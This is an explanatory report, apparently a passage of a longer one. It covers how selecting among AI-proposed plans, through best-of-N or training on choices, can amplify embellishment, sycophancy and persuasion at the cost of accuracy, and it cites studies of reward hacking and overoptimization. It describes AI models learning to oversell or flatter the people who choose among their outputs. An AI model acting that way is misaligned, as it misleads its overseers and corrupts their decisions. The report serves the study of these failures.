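# Selection pressure and learned incentives in AI systems that propose options for people to choose

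## What are propose-and-select systems, and what counts as a learned incentive?

In a propose-and-select system, an AI model generates several candidate plans, answers or designs and somebody else picks one. Suppose a city on a tidal river asks a language model for ten flood-defence plans. Some raise the sea walls, some restore wetlands, and one moves a neighbourhood uphill. An official picks one and discards the rest. The model is the proposer and the official is the chooser, though the chooser can also be a second model that stands in for a person's preferences.

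The arrangement is attractive because a person decides. But the official can only go by what is on the page, so a plan may win because it would keep the water out or because it reads well. Selection pressure is the tendency of any choice process to favour some features of proposals over others. The proposer may or may not learn from this pressure, depending on what happens to the official's choice after the meeting.

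### The open agency model

In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), the Oxford researcher Eric Drexler argued that propose-and-select should be the general pattern for using powerful AI on large tasks. In an open agency, people supply the goal as a prompt. Generative models propose a range of plans, critics (which may themselves be models) help select among them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule. Separate monitors watch the results and trigger revisions. Drexler was arguing against a picture that had long dominated thinking about AI risk, in which a single agent with its own goals makes plans internally, perhaps in secret, and then carries them out.

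Such a system routinely discards most of what its generative models produce. This matters for safety because a bad plan does no damage if nobody picks it. The plans are also documents that people and other models can read. Drexler adds that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. This is sensible advice, but following it also creates selection pressure for good explanations, which can look much like good sales pitches to the official choosing a plan.

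Drexler's model describes roles, and he says explicitly that one very capable system could fill any or all of them. He says little about how the systems became good at their roles, beyond suggesting in a footnote that training on human feedback could fit them to the work. This omission matters because training a proposer on whether people accept its advice rewards manipulation as well as good advice, a danger Drexler had raised in earlier work. A commenter on the essay objected that even if every component is mostly aligned, the whole system can still face pressure in a bad direction, such as towards ever larger budgets.

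Suppose two cities use the same model. In one, the plan the official chooses goes to the engineers, and the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, don't change. This model is a frozen proposer. In the other city, the supplier records which plan the official chose and adjusts the weights to make similar proposals more likely. This makes the model a choice-trained proposer. The two systems behave the same way on the first day and are under the same selection pressure, but that pressure can change the weights only in the choice-trained proposer.

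### Sampling, scoring and training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

π(*y* | *x*) = π(*y*₁ | *x*) × π(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × π(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

Sampling means drawing tokens at random according to those probabilities, so one prompt can yield ten different flood plans. The model's policy, π, is its full distribution over answers. The base policy is that distribution before any selection or preference training.

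The official who reads ten plans and keeps one is doing best-of-N by hand, with N equal to ten. In the automated version, a program draws N outputs from a model, scores each and keeps the top one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, notes that the more expensive tiers of chat products often use related techniques, which use extra computation to get one better answer. Best-of-N leaves the model unchanged. Rejection sampling generates and scores outputs in the same way, commonly 10 to 30 or more per prompt, but then trains the model on the top-scoring ones. This training step is also the difference between the two cities.

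No official can read a million plans, so developers who want scores in bulk train a reward model, which predicts from a stock of human comparisons which output people will prefer. The usual form gives each output a score *r* and sets

P(people prefer *a* to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))).

Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points gives it an 88% chance. The scores reflect what swayed the people who made the comparisons, so if length or a confident tone swayed them, the reward model will tend to give higher scores to options that are long or sound confident. Lambert therefore treats the model's output as a proxy for what users actually want.

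In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a model that can follow instructions, train a reward model on human comparisons, and then repeatedly sample outputs, score them and adjust the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Preference training is the broader term for any training on which outputs people preferred. It includes RLHF, rejection sampling with a reward model, and methods that train directly on the comparisons without a reward model. As of 2026, preference training is one part of how developers finish a model. Another part, which has grown quickly, rewards answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. A program can't check a flood plan this way. It may take decades to learn whether the plan works, but the official's approval is available the same day.

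Developers also need to know how far training has moved a model, and the standard measure is KL divergence. For a new distribution P and an old one Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(*y*) log( P(*y*) / Q(*y*) ),

with the sum running over all possible outputs. To keep the arithmetic short, say every flood plan is either a sea wall or a wetland. If the base policy proposes each half the time, and after training the model proposes walls 80% of the time, the divergence is 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4, or about 0.19 using natural logarithms. Identical distributions give zero. In RLHF, developers usually subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward, so that the model pays a price for drifting from where it began.

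A large divergence does not show that a model has learned anything. Best-of-N changes no weights, but the outputs it selects follow a different distribution from the base policy. Most papers calculate the divergence between the two as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.40 for ten plans. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true divergence can be far lower, using the case of a model with only two possible outputs. In the wall-or-wetland example above, a chooser who always prefers walls can raise their share from half to at most 100%, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as the model draws more plans.

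### A causal test

To tell learning apart from filtering, we have to ask what would have happened otherwise. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of question to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as a valve would, but it is not an agent, because it would be the same rock if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set a different price if its customers cared less about cost.

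Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right on an icy floor, and one time in four it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right wins the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and going left wins it 30% of the time. If the probability that the cheese is on the right changes to 0.1, and the mouse can learn this over repeated trials, it will switch to going left, which is the evidence that it was moving to get the cheese.

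This test works only if the system can adapt its policy to the change. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues distinguish such changes from those that come after the policy is fixed. Moving the cheese once, without warning, would reveal nothing about the mouse's reasons, because the mouse would have had no chance to adjust.

Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on where its boundary is drawn. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with its design process, because the designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the rewiring. Similarly, a learned policy with fixed weights is generally not an agent on their definition, but the policy together with the training that produced it is. Although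 people interact with the finished model, the wider boundary suits this report because the worry about choice-trained proposers concerns what the training process responds to.

A learned incentive, then, is a disposition that training produced because it led to being chosen, and that would have been different had choosers rewarded something else. To test for one, keep the prompt, the starting model and the random draws as they were, change only the officials' taste before any training on choices begins, and run the whole process again. With invented numbers for the two cities, the result would look like this:

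| | Officials favour walls | Officials favour wetlands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen proposer: its ten plans | 5 walls, 5 wetlands | 5 walls, 5 wetlands |
| Frozen proposer: the plan that wins | wall | wetland |
| Choice-trained proposer: its ten plans after many rounds | 8 walls, 2 wetlands | 2 walls, 8 wetlands |

The officials' preferences affect which of the frozen proposer's ten plans wins, but not which plans it writes. When the proposer is trained on their choices, those preferences also change the plans it writes. If the plans differed in confident prose and frank discussion of what could go wrong, instead of walls and wetlands, the table would show how the officials' preference for reassurance could end up in the proposer's weights.

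The frozen proposer's plans stay the same only if the model cannot learn the officials' taste in another way. Officials who love wetlands may have published a lot about them, and the model's original training may have included that writing. The city may also state its preferences in the prompt, and MacDermott and colleagues point out that language models can pick up some things from the prompt alone. Kenton and colleagues check for this by cutting the link between a decision and its effects and seeing whether the adaptation stops. Here that would mean training another copy on winners picked at random. If that copy's plans still follow the officials' taste, the officials' choices of winners did not cause the adaptation.

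Whether a proposer is frozen also depends on which choosers are meant. If a city buys a commercial chatbot and never sends its officials' choices back to the supplier, the proposer is frozen relative to those officials. But the supplier has very probably trained the model on preference comparisons made by paid annotators or other users. The model would propose the same plans if the officials' taste changed, but it might have proposed different ones if the annotators' taste had been different during training.

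Putting a reward model between the official and the proposer does not remove the dependence either. Kenton and colleagues discuss a content recommender that might learn to nudge users towards views that make their clicks easier to predict. One suggested fix is to train the recommender on clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. They reply that this depends on how the user model was made. If developers fitted it to past clicks, a change in how people react to content would change the predictions, and through them the recommender. Similarly, when a proposer is trained against a reward model of past officials, the officials' susceptibilities can shape what it writes even if no official takes part in the training.

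A set-up can also contain an incentive that no model has learned. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, say that a system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when, roughly, the variable lies on a causal path from the system's decision to whatever it optimises. When the system is trained on the official's choices, the official's opinion lies on such a path, so the set-up rewards changing that opinion. They add that behaviour also depends on the learning algorithm and limits on computation. A model could fail to learn the incentive if the training run was short or if no sampled plan happened to flatter the official.

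### Persuasion from other sources

A flood plan that reads like a brochure is weak evidence of a learned incentive. Language models first learn by predicting human writing, and much of that writing is meant to persuade. A model trained on consultants' bids will reproduce their phrasing even if it has no incentive of its own to persuade. Drexler accepts a description of models trained only on prediction as able to simulate a wide range of human characters, presumably including salesmen, while having no goals of their own.

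The prompt is another source. If the city asks for plans "that will convince the council", a frozen proposer will try to produce convincing plans. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) encounters the same difficulty in research on deception by language models. Experiments can give evidence of a mechanism that produces deceptive answers, but the objective behind those answers may have come entirely from outside the model, and none of the designs the paper tested could rule this out. The retraining comparison avoids part of this problem because it holds the prompt and the starting model constant and tests only whether the choices made a difference. However, it is expensive, and an outsider with access to a single finished model cannot run it.

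*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. It proposes modeling how a system would behave if it were pursuing a given goal, then checking how well that model predicts what the system does. With official approval as the candidate goal, this method might measure how approval-seeking a proposer's plans are. A high score would not rule out imitation, because text copied from people who sought approval can also fit the prediction.

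Even a clear positive result from retraining does not show what the disposition is. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a sycophantic language model that adapts its answers to the user's political leanings. They suggest that its goal might be to please the user or to get more reward. As long as pleasing users earns reward, either goal would lead to the same answers.

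## What does selection do when the proposer never learns from it?

Being chosen does not change a frozen proposer, so it cannot have learned to please the official who is choosing. The official can still end up with a misleading plan. Suppose that one in twenty of the model's flood plans contains embellished claims that the engineering does not support, because some of the consultants' reports in its training data contained such claims. If the official always prefers an embellished plan to a plain one, they will choose an embellished plan whenever the options include one.

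An embellished plan then wins whenever the batch contains at least one. Each plan has a 0.95 chance of being plain, so all N are plain with probability 0.95^N, and

P(an embellished plan wins) = 1 − 0.95^N.

The model embellishes 5% of its plans, however many the official reads. If the official reads only one, the chance that the chosen plan is embellished is also 5%. It rises to 40% with ten plans and 92% with fifty. The increase comes from the official's preference for embellished plans and the number of plans they read.

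An auditor who looked only at the winning plans might well conclude that the model had learned to oversell. Including the discarded plans would correct the mistake, because only 5% of all the plans from many meetings would be embellished. Comparing winners from different years would also help. If officials kept reading ten plans at a meeting, 40% of a frozen proposer's winning plans would still be embellished next year, whereas training on the officials' choices could raise that figure.

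### How far selection can go

In this example, even the most gullible chooser would pick an embellished option at most 40% of the time, because the other 60% of batches contain none. More generally, an output *y* can win only if the model draws it at least once in N attempts, and the chance of that is at most N times π(*y*), its probability under the base policy. Best-of-N can therefore multiply an output's probability by at most N.

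The limit is loose for common outputs and tight for rare ones. If the model writes an output 5% of the time, the limit for a batch of ten is 50%, a little above the true maximum of 40%, and the limit for a batch of fifty is 250%, which rules out nothing. A plan that the model writes once in a million attempts can win at most one in 100,000 batches of ten.

Choosing among N draws can make an output at most N times as likely as it is under the base policy, so an output the base policy never produces still has zero probability. For example, an official who favors proposals with forged letters of support will never receive one from a model that never forges them. A language model gives almost every string some probability above zero, so in practice "never" means too rarely to turn up in N draws.

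The limit also caps how often the official sees a plan they would badly misjudge. If only one in a thousand of the plans the model writes is like that, at most 1% of batches of ten contain one, whatever the official's weaknesses are.

Two common arrangements weaken the guarantee. In the first, a reward model screens many drafts before a person sees any. If it screens 1,000 drafts and sends ten to the official, the relevant N is 1,000. A kind of plan that appears once in a thousand drafts will be in the pool 63% of the time, and the official will see it if the reward model scores it highly enough. The second arrangement applies selection at every step of a longer exchange. Picking the best of 12 replies at each of seven turns can multiply the probability of a whole conversation by up to 12⁷, or about 36 million.

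### Which features gain

The limit caps how much an output can gain but doesn't determine which outputs gain. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows exactly which ones do. The paper is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false, but its Theorem 3 applies to any measurable feature of an output.

The theorem uses the reward quantile U(*y*), which is the share of the base policy's outputs that score no higher than *y*. A plan of median appeal has a quantile of 0.5, and a plan that beats 99% of the others has a quantile of 0.99. To win, a plan has to beat N − 1 other independent draws, which happens with probability U(*y*)^(N−1). Any of the N draws might be the winner, so the distribution of winners is

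π_N(*y*) = π(*y*) × N × U(*y*)^(N−1).

U is at most 1, so the multiplier is at most N, the limit derived above. With ten plans, the multiplier is close to 10 for the most appealing plans the model can write, 3.9 at the 90th percentile and 0.02 at the median. Selection makes only plans above roughly the 77th percentile more likely.

Now let *g* be any feature of a plan, such as its length, or a variable equal to 1 if the plan is embellished and 0 if it is not. The theorem says

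average of *g* among winners − average of *g* among all outputs = N × Cov(*g*, U^(N−1)).

The proof needs little more than the definition of covariance, which is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. By the formula for the winners' distribution, the average of *g* among winners is N times the average of *g* × U^(N−1). Probabilities sum to 1 both before and after selection, so the multiplier N × U^(N−1) averages 1, and U^(N−1) averages 1/N. Subtracting the original average of *g* from the winners' average therefore gives N times the covariance of *g* and U^(N−1). The result holds for every N, provided there are no ties for first place.

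In the flood example, the embellished plans occupy the top 5% of quantiles. With N = 10, the average of *g* × U⁹ is the area under u⁹ between 0.95 and 1, which is 0.0401. The product of the separate averages is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005, so the covariance is their difference, 0.0351. Multiplying by 10 gives 0.351, or about 35 percentage points, and adding the original 5% gives 40% again.

The theorem is more useful when the official's taste is less simple. With two plans, the change depends on whether plans with the feature rank higher on average. This is close to the reward gap, the difference in average score between proposals with a feature and proposals without it. As N grows, the weight U^(N−1) shifts towards the top of the ranking, and the average matters less. Suppose embellished plans occupy the quantiles from 0.90 to 0.95, and a few superb plain plans occupy everything above. An embellished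 plan then wins with probability 0.95^N − 0.90^N, which is 25% among ten plans, 7% among fifty and under 1% among a hundred. With enough plans, selection nearly eliminates embellished plans even though they still rank much higher on average than plain ones.

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the reward gap predicts the effect of selection. They took factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then ran best-of-N on a separate model. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had the higher average score and less sycophantic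 on the rest.

The same reward model and selection procedure made the behaviour more common on some questions and less common on others. The paper derives a parallel result for preference training and attributes the gap to the people who rated the answers. The estimate of 30–40% is less certain than the theorem because the agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions, and the authors acknowledge that the reward models may have been responding partly to an encouraging style. The reward models also had at most about 7 billion parameters, which is small.

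### The optimizer's curse

Selection can mislead even when the model embellishes nothing. Suppose the model writes ten honest plans and the official judges each one fairly but imprecisely. The plans' true values average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and so do the official's errors. The official sees only the sum of each plan's true value and the error, which has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

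The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning plan looks 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18 better than average. But true value accounts for only half of the variation in what the official sees. When values and errors are independent and normal, with averages of zero,

expected true value = apparent value × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)),

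and here the fraction is one half. The winner is really about 1.09 better than average. The official was equally likely to overrate or underrate any given plan, but the plan that comes out on top is probably one that the official overrated.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. In its simplest example, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard error of 1, yet the highest estimate averages 0.85. The expected disappointment shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. When the true values are one standard error apart, it is 0.54. The 2006 paper reported 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

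Choosing the plan that looks best is still worthwhile despite the curse. A plan picked at random would be worth 0 on average, and an official with perfect judgement would get 1.54, so 1.09 is a good result, even though the plan looks better than it is. If the official reads fifty plans, the winner looks about 3.18 better than average and is really 1.59 better, so both the plan's real value and the disappointment are larger.

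A bigger problem appears when some plans are harder to judge than others. Say five of the ten plans are concrete and five are vague, and the official's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the concrete plans and 2 on the vague ones. The two groups are equally good on average, and the official isn't biased towards either. Selection still favours the vague plans, which win about 78% of the time, because larger errors produce more of the very high scores that win.

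Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which shrinks each estimate towards the average according to how noisy it is. In this example the official should multiply the scores of concrete plans by 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, and the scores of vague plans by 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. A vague plan that scored 4 then drops to 0.8 and loses to a concrete plan that scored 1.5, which drops to 1.2. When all the plans are equally hard to judge, the correction doesn't change the winner, but it gives the official a more realistic estimate of its value. In practice the official has to know how unreliable each judgement is, which is hard to tell from a confidently written plan.

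### When more options make the result worse

With independent, normally distributed errors of equal size, reading more plans always improves the winner on average. With rare but large errors, reading more plans can make the winner worse. In the 5% example, suppose the official judges plain plans perfectly but ranks embellished plans above all of them, even though embellished plans are only average in quality. The winner's average true value is then 0.95^N times the expected best of N plain plans.

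| Plans read | Winners that are embellished | Average true value of the winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.51 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.92 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.67 |
| 50 | 92% | 0.17 |

The value peaks at about 0.94 with seven or eight plans. Beyond that, the growing chance that an embellished plan wins lowers the average value more than the improvement in the best plain plan raises it. An official who reads fifty plans does worse than one who reads two.

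Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this kind of rise and fall in language models. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human. They used its verdicts to train smaller proxy reward models, ran best-of-N against the proxies, and checked how the gold model scored the winners. As N grew, the gold score went up and then came down. They fitted the curve

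R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the winners and the base policy, and α and β depend on the proxy. Bigger proxies and more training data both gave better gold scores. The researchers chose the formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted a run that went up to 60,000.

The formula puts the peak at *d* = α/2β and returns the score to its starting level at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. Under the usual formula, the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of draws, N, from 3.6 at a hundred draws to about 10 at 60,000. Taken literally, these formulas imply that a score that peaked at a hundred draws would return to its starting level only at about five million. This decline is far gentler than in the flood example, where the chooser has one glaring weakness and one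 in twenty of the model's plans triggers it.

Gao and colleagues point out that the optimizer's curse alone cannot explain their result. Under its usual assumptions, the gold score should keep rising with the proxy score, but more slowly. The downturn means that either the errors had some other distribution or something besides noise contributed. Their experiment was also limited because it used GPT-3-generation models and a second reward model in place of a human. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats it as the closest precedent, and notes that the earlier study did not find an explicit law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data.

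More recent work found the same rise and fall without a stand-in for the human. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) ran best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. Accuracy under ordinary best-of-N rose and then fell as the number of samples, N, increased. The paper also tested a version that marks down options whose estimated reward is uncertain, a principle borrowed from reinforcement learning, where it is called pessimism. That version's accuracy kept improving as N grew.

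*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four paths that true quality can take as selection gets stronger: it can improve throughout, improve and then deteriorate, deteriorate and then improve, or deteriorate from the start. The example in which embellished plans ranked just below a few superb ones would follow the third path if the embellished plans did enough harm. For the second path, the paper defines a hacking threshold, the point past which further selection distorts the output without improving it. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, to work out when best-of-N keeps improving and when it goes wrong, and reports datasets of both kinds.

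This makes it hard to say in general whether best-of-N is a good method, and theorists have disagreed about it. Huang and colleagues judged it by the average true reward of the winner and found it suboptimal. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, instead judged it by win rate, which is how often the selected answer beats an ordinary one from the base policy under the true preference. They found that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal by this measure, assuming the reward model seldom ranks pairs of typical answers differently from the true preference.

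Sriraman and Block favour win rate because human preferences arrive as comparisons, so there may be no true numerical reward to average. That is reasonable for chat, but less so for flood defences, because win rate counts a slightly clumsy plan and a plan that floods the city as one loss each. They also show that a reward model can be accurate on comparisons without guaranteeing a good average reward. They agree with Huang and colleagues that a large N leads to reward hacking, in which the winner has a high score but poor true quality. They propose a variant that penalises answers the base policy was unlikely to produce, and prove that its performance does not get worse as N grows.

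Not always choosing the top-scoring option seems to help only a little. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. As N, the number of candidate movements, increased, selection increasingly favoured movements whose predicted scores were too optimistic. With N fixed at 75, the researchers tried picking a candidate at random, weighted towards higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. They describe the benefit as modest, and no single setting gave both the most safely completed tasks and the fewest safety violations under every type of scoring error.

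### Selecting for persuasion

In these experiments, the chooser was meant to pick good outputs and sometimes picked bad ones. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) instead used a chooser that selected for persuasiveness. Nearly 77,000 UK adults took part in its three studies, discussing political issues with language models and rating their agreement with a set of statements before and afterwards. The models had instructions to argue for a particular position, so they were already persuading on request, and the experiment isolates how much selection added.

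The researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations, making a reward model that predicts how far each reply would shift a person's opinion. In the selection condition, the talking model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would persuade most. The paper classes this as "post-training", but only the reward model had learned anything about persuasion, since the talking model was a frozen proposer. In a separate condition, the researchers fine-tuned the talking model itself on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. They also varied the prompt, and the most effective version contained instructions to argue with facts and evidence.

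| What changed | Effect on persuasion (percentage points) | Effect on share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model picks each reply (open models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.26, not statistically significant | +4.89 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.29 compared with a basic prompt | −10 to −16 compared with other prompts, for GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o |

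Selection made the open models, two versions of Llama, more persuasive and slightly less accurate. It raised the smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points of opinion change to about 9, level with a much larger commercial model. Fine-tuning did not measurably increase persuasion, and the fine-tuned models made more accurate claims. The prompt increased persuasion about as much as selection did, but it reduced accuracy much more on the models where the researchers report its effect on accuracy. The paper's main finding, that methods which increase persuasion tend to reduce accuracy, therefore covers quite different mechanisms. Most of the lost accuracy in this comparison came with the prompt.

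On commercial models the reward model added only 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less variation to select from. This fits Theorem 3, because if all the candidates are about equally persuasive, persuasiveness has almost no covariance with anything, and selection cannot increase it much. The researchers also think their procedure understates what selection could do, because all the candidates at each turn came from the same prompt. Replies written under different persuasive strategies would have given the reward model more variety.

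The inaccuracy of the persuasive replies seems to have been mostly a by-product of what made them persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but it did not become more persuasive. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per claim, and selection on the open models added about one claim per conversation. The extra claims would therefore explain only a small part of the 2.32 points, so the reward model was probably selecting for other qualities too.

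Whether selecting for persuasion harms the person choosing also depends on whether anyone argues the other side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges to answer questions about science-fiction stories they were not allowed to read. In the consultancy version, one model that had read the story argued for a single answer, which was wrong half the time. In the debate version, two models argued for opposite answers. The researchers made the arguers more persuasive using best-of-N, in which another model picked the arguments most likely to convince a judge.

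As stronger selection made the arguers more persuasive, judges became more accurate in debates. They became less accurate with a lone consultant, because consultants defending wrong answers gained more from selection than those defending right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier preference training had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers, leaving more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones. With selection from 16 arguments, human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. The trend across strengths of selection comes from judges that were language models. Persuasiveness stopped improving beyond about 16 candidates, although the researchers had also changed the sampling settings at that point.

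An official reading ten flood plans gets ten competing pitches and no rebuttals, which is not quite the same as judging a debate or a consultancy. The debates also had safeguards that a planning meeting may lack. The model judges favoured longer arguments even when they were worse, so the researchers imposed strict word limits. Both sides could quote the story through a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. When the researchers removed the quotations and left only the arguments, accuracy fell in both debates and consultancies, because a model defending a wrong answer could lie more easily.

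## What changes when past choices become training data?

Now suppose that once a year the supplier collects the plans that flood officials picked and rejected, and uses them to update the model's weights. There are several ways to do this, and they differ most in how they treat the rejected plans.

### From a choice to a weight update

The simplest method is for the supplier to fine-tune the model on the winning plans and discard the losing ones. Training raises the probability of each winner token by token, just as it would for a plan written by a person. The losers become less likely only because probabilities have to sum to 1. Discarding them keeps training stable, because a winner's log-probability can rise no higher than zero, where the model is certain to write it, but a loser's can fall without limit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats dropping negative examples as a simple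 way to avoid the catastrophic failures they can cause.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses winners and losers together. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, describe it as turning preference training into a classification problem. The supplier pairs the winner *w* with a loser *l* and compares each plan's probability with its probability under a fixed reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. Training then widens the gap

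log( π(*w*) / π_ref(*w*) ) − log( π(*l*) / π_ref(*l*) ).

Only the gap counts, so training can succeed even if the winner becomes less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls further.

In RLHF, the rejected plans go into the reward model's training data as examples that should get lower scores. The proposer is then trained mostly on new plans that only the reward model has scored. If the reward model learned from the officials' choices to favor confident prose, that bias affects the scores of all these new plans.

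The supplier can also skip the reward model and train on officials' verdicts as they arrive. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the model writes several outputs for one prompt, and each gets a reward. Each output's weight is the number of standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Training makes outputs with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. Suppose an accepted plan gets a reward of 1 and a rejected plan gets 0. If the official accepts one plan in a group of ten, the average reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the accepted plan gets a weight of +3 and each rejected plan gets −1/3. If the official accepts all ten or none, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

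*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with fine-tuning on accepted outputs, using the same prompts and the same chooser, a program that checked answers to counting puzzles. The GRPO models solved 8 to 11 percentage points more of the test puzzles. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the gap, because Chaudhry tuned the fine-tuning method with 27 trial runs and used a published recipe for GRPO. Sampling fresh answers from the updated fine-tuned model in three rounds closed about 30% of the largest gap. The rest could come from GRPO's learning from rejected answers or from its far more frequent resampling (300 times), and the experiment does not separate the two.

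In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained three models on accepted answers alone and on rejected answers alone. Accepted answers made the outputs shorter and less varied, while rejected answers kept them varied and encouraged new phrasing. Neither worked well alone. One model learned to guess without reasoning when trained only on accepted answers, and produced garbled text when trained only on rejected ones. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) likewise reports that putting too much weight on accepted answers quickly narrows what a model writes.

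When a task has a right answer, a rejected output is wrong, but a rejected flood plan may be nearly as good as the winner, and GRPO will still lower its probability.

### Repeated rounds

Much of the theory concerns the simplest method, in which a developer repeatedly fine-tunes a model on the options people chose. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) uses image generators as its motivating example. Midjourney offers four images for a prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge. A public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged images, which later models can train on.

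In their model, a chooser looks at K outputs and picks each with a probability that depends on its score *r*. If we call *A*(*x*) = e^*r*(*x*) the appeal of an output, then

P(pick *x*) = *A*(*x*) / (total appeal of the K outputs).

With two outputs, this is the reward-model formula from earlier. The developer trains the next model only on the chosen outputs, and Ferbach and colleagues assume that the new model reproduces the distribution of those outputs exactly.

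When K is large, the total appeal of a batch is close to K times the average, so a single copy of *x* wins with probability close to *A*(*x*) / (K × average appeal). A batch contains K × *p*_t(*x*) copies of *x* on average, where *p*_t is the model's distribution after *t* rounds. Multiplying the two gives

*p*_(t+1)(*x*) = *p*_t(*x*) × *A*(*x*) / (average appeal under *p*_t).

Each round therefore multiplies an output's probability by its appeal relative to the average. With K candidates, the multiplier is always below K, much like the limit on best-of-N. But here the limit applies to each round, so the limit on the combined multiplier after *t* rounds is K^t.

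The average appeal of the model's outputs rises every round. In the limit of many candidates, the gain equals the variance of the appeal divided by its average. For any number of candidates K, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the gain is at least (K − 1)/K times the variance, divided by the highest appeal available. The model changes quickly while its outputs differ a lot in appeal and stops changing once they are all equally appealing. If the process continues indefinitely, the only outputs left are the most appealing ones that the original model could write.

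Applying the update *t* times multiplies the original probabilities by *A*(*x*)^t, which is e^(*t* × *r*(*x*)), and rescales them to sum to 1. RLHF maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, and its ideal solution multiplies the original probabilities by e^(*r*(*x*)/β). The two results are identical when β = 1/*t*, even though the supplier in Ferbach and colleagues' model has no reward model and discards every rejected output. Each extra round of fine-tuning on winners therefore has the same effect as weakening the regularisation in RLHF, although nobody decides to weaken it. One round matches β = 1, and ten rounds match β = 0.1.

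To see what this does to the flood plans, suppose that embellishment doubles a plan's odds of being picked. This is a much weaker preference than that of the earlier official, who always took an embellished plan if there was one. At the start 5% of the plans are embellished, which is odds of 1 to 19. Each round doubles those odds:

- after one round they are 2 to 19, or 9.5% of plans;
- after five rounds they are 32 to 19, or 63%;
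- after ten rounds they are 1,024 to 19, or 98%.

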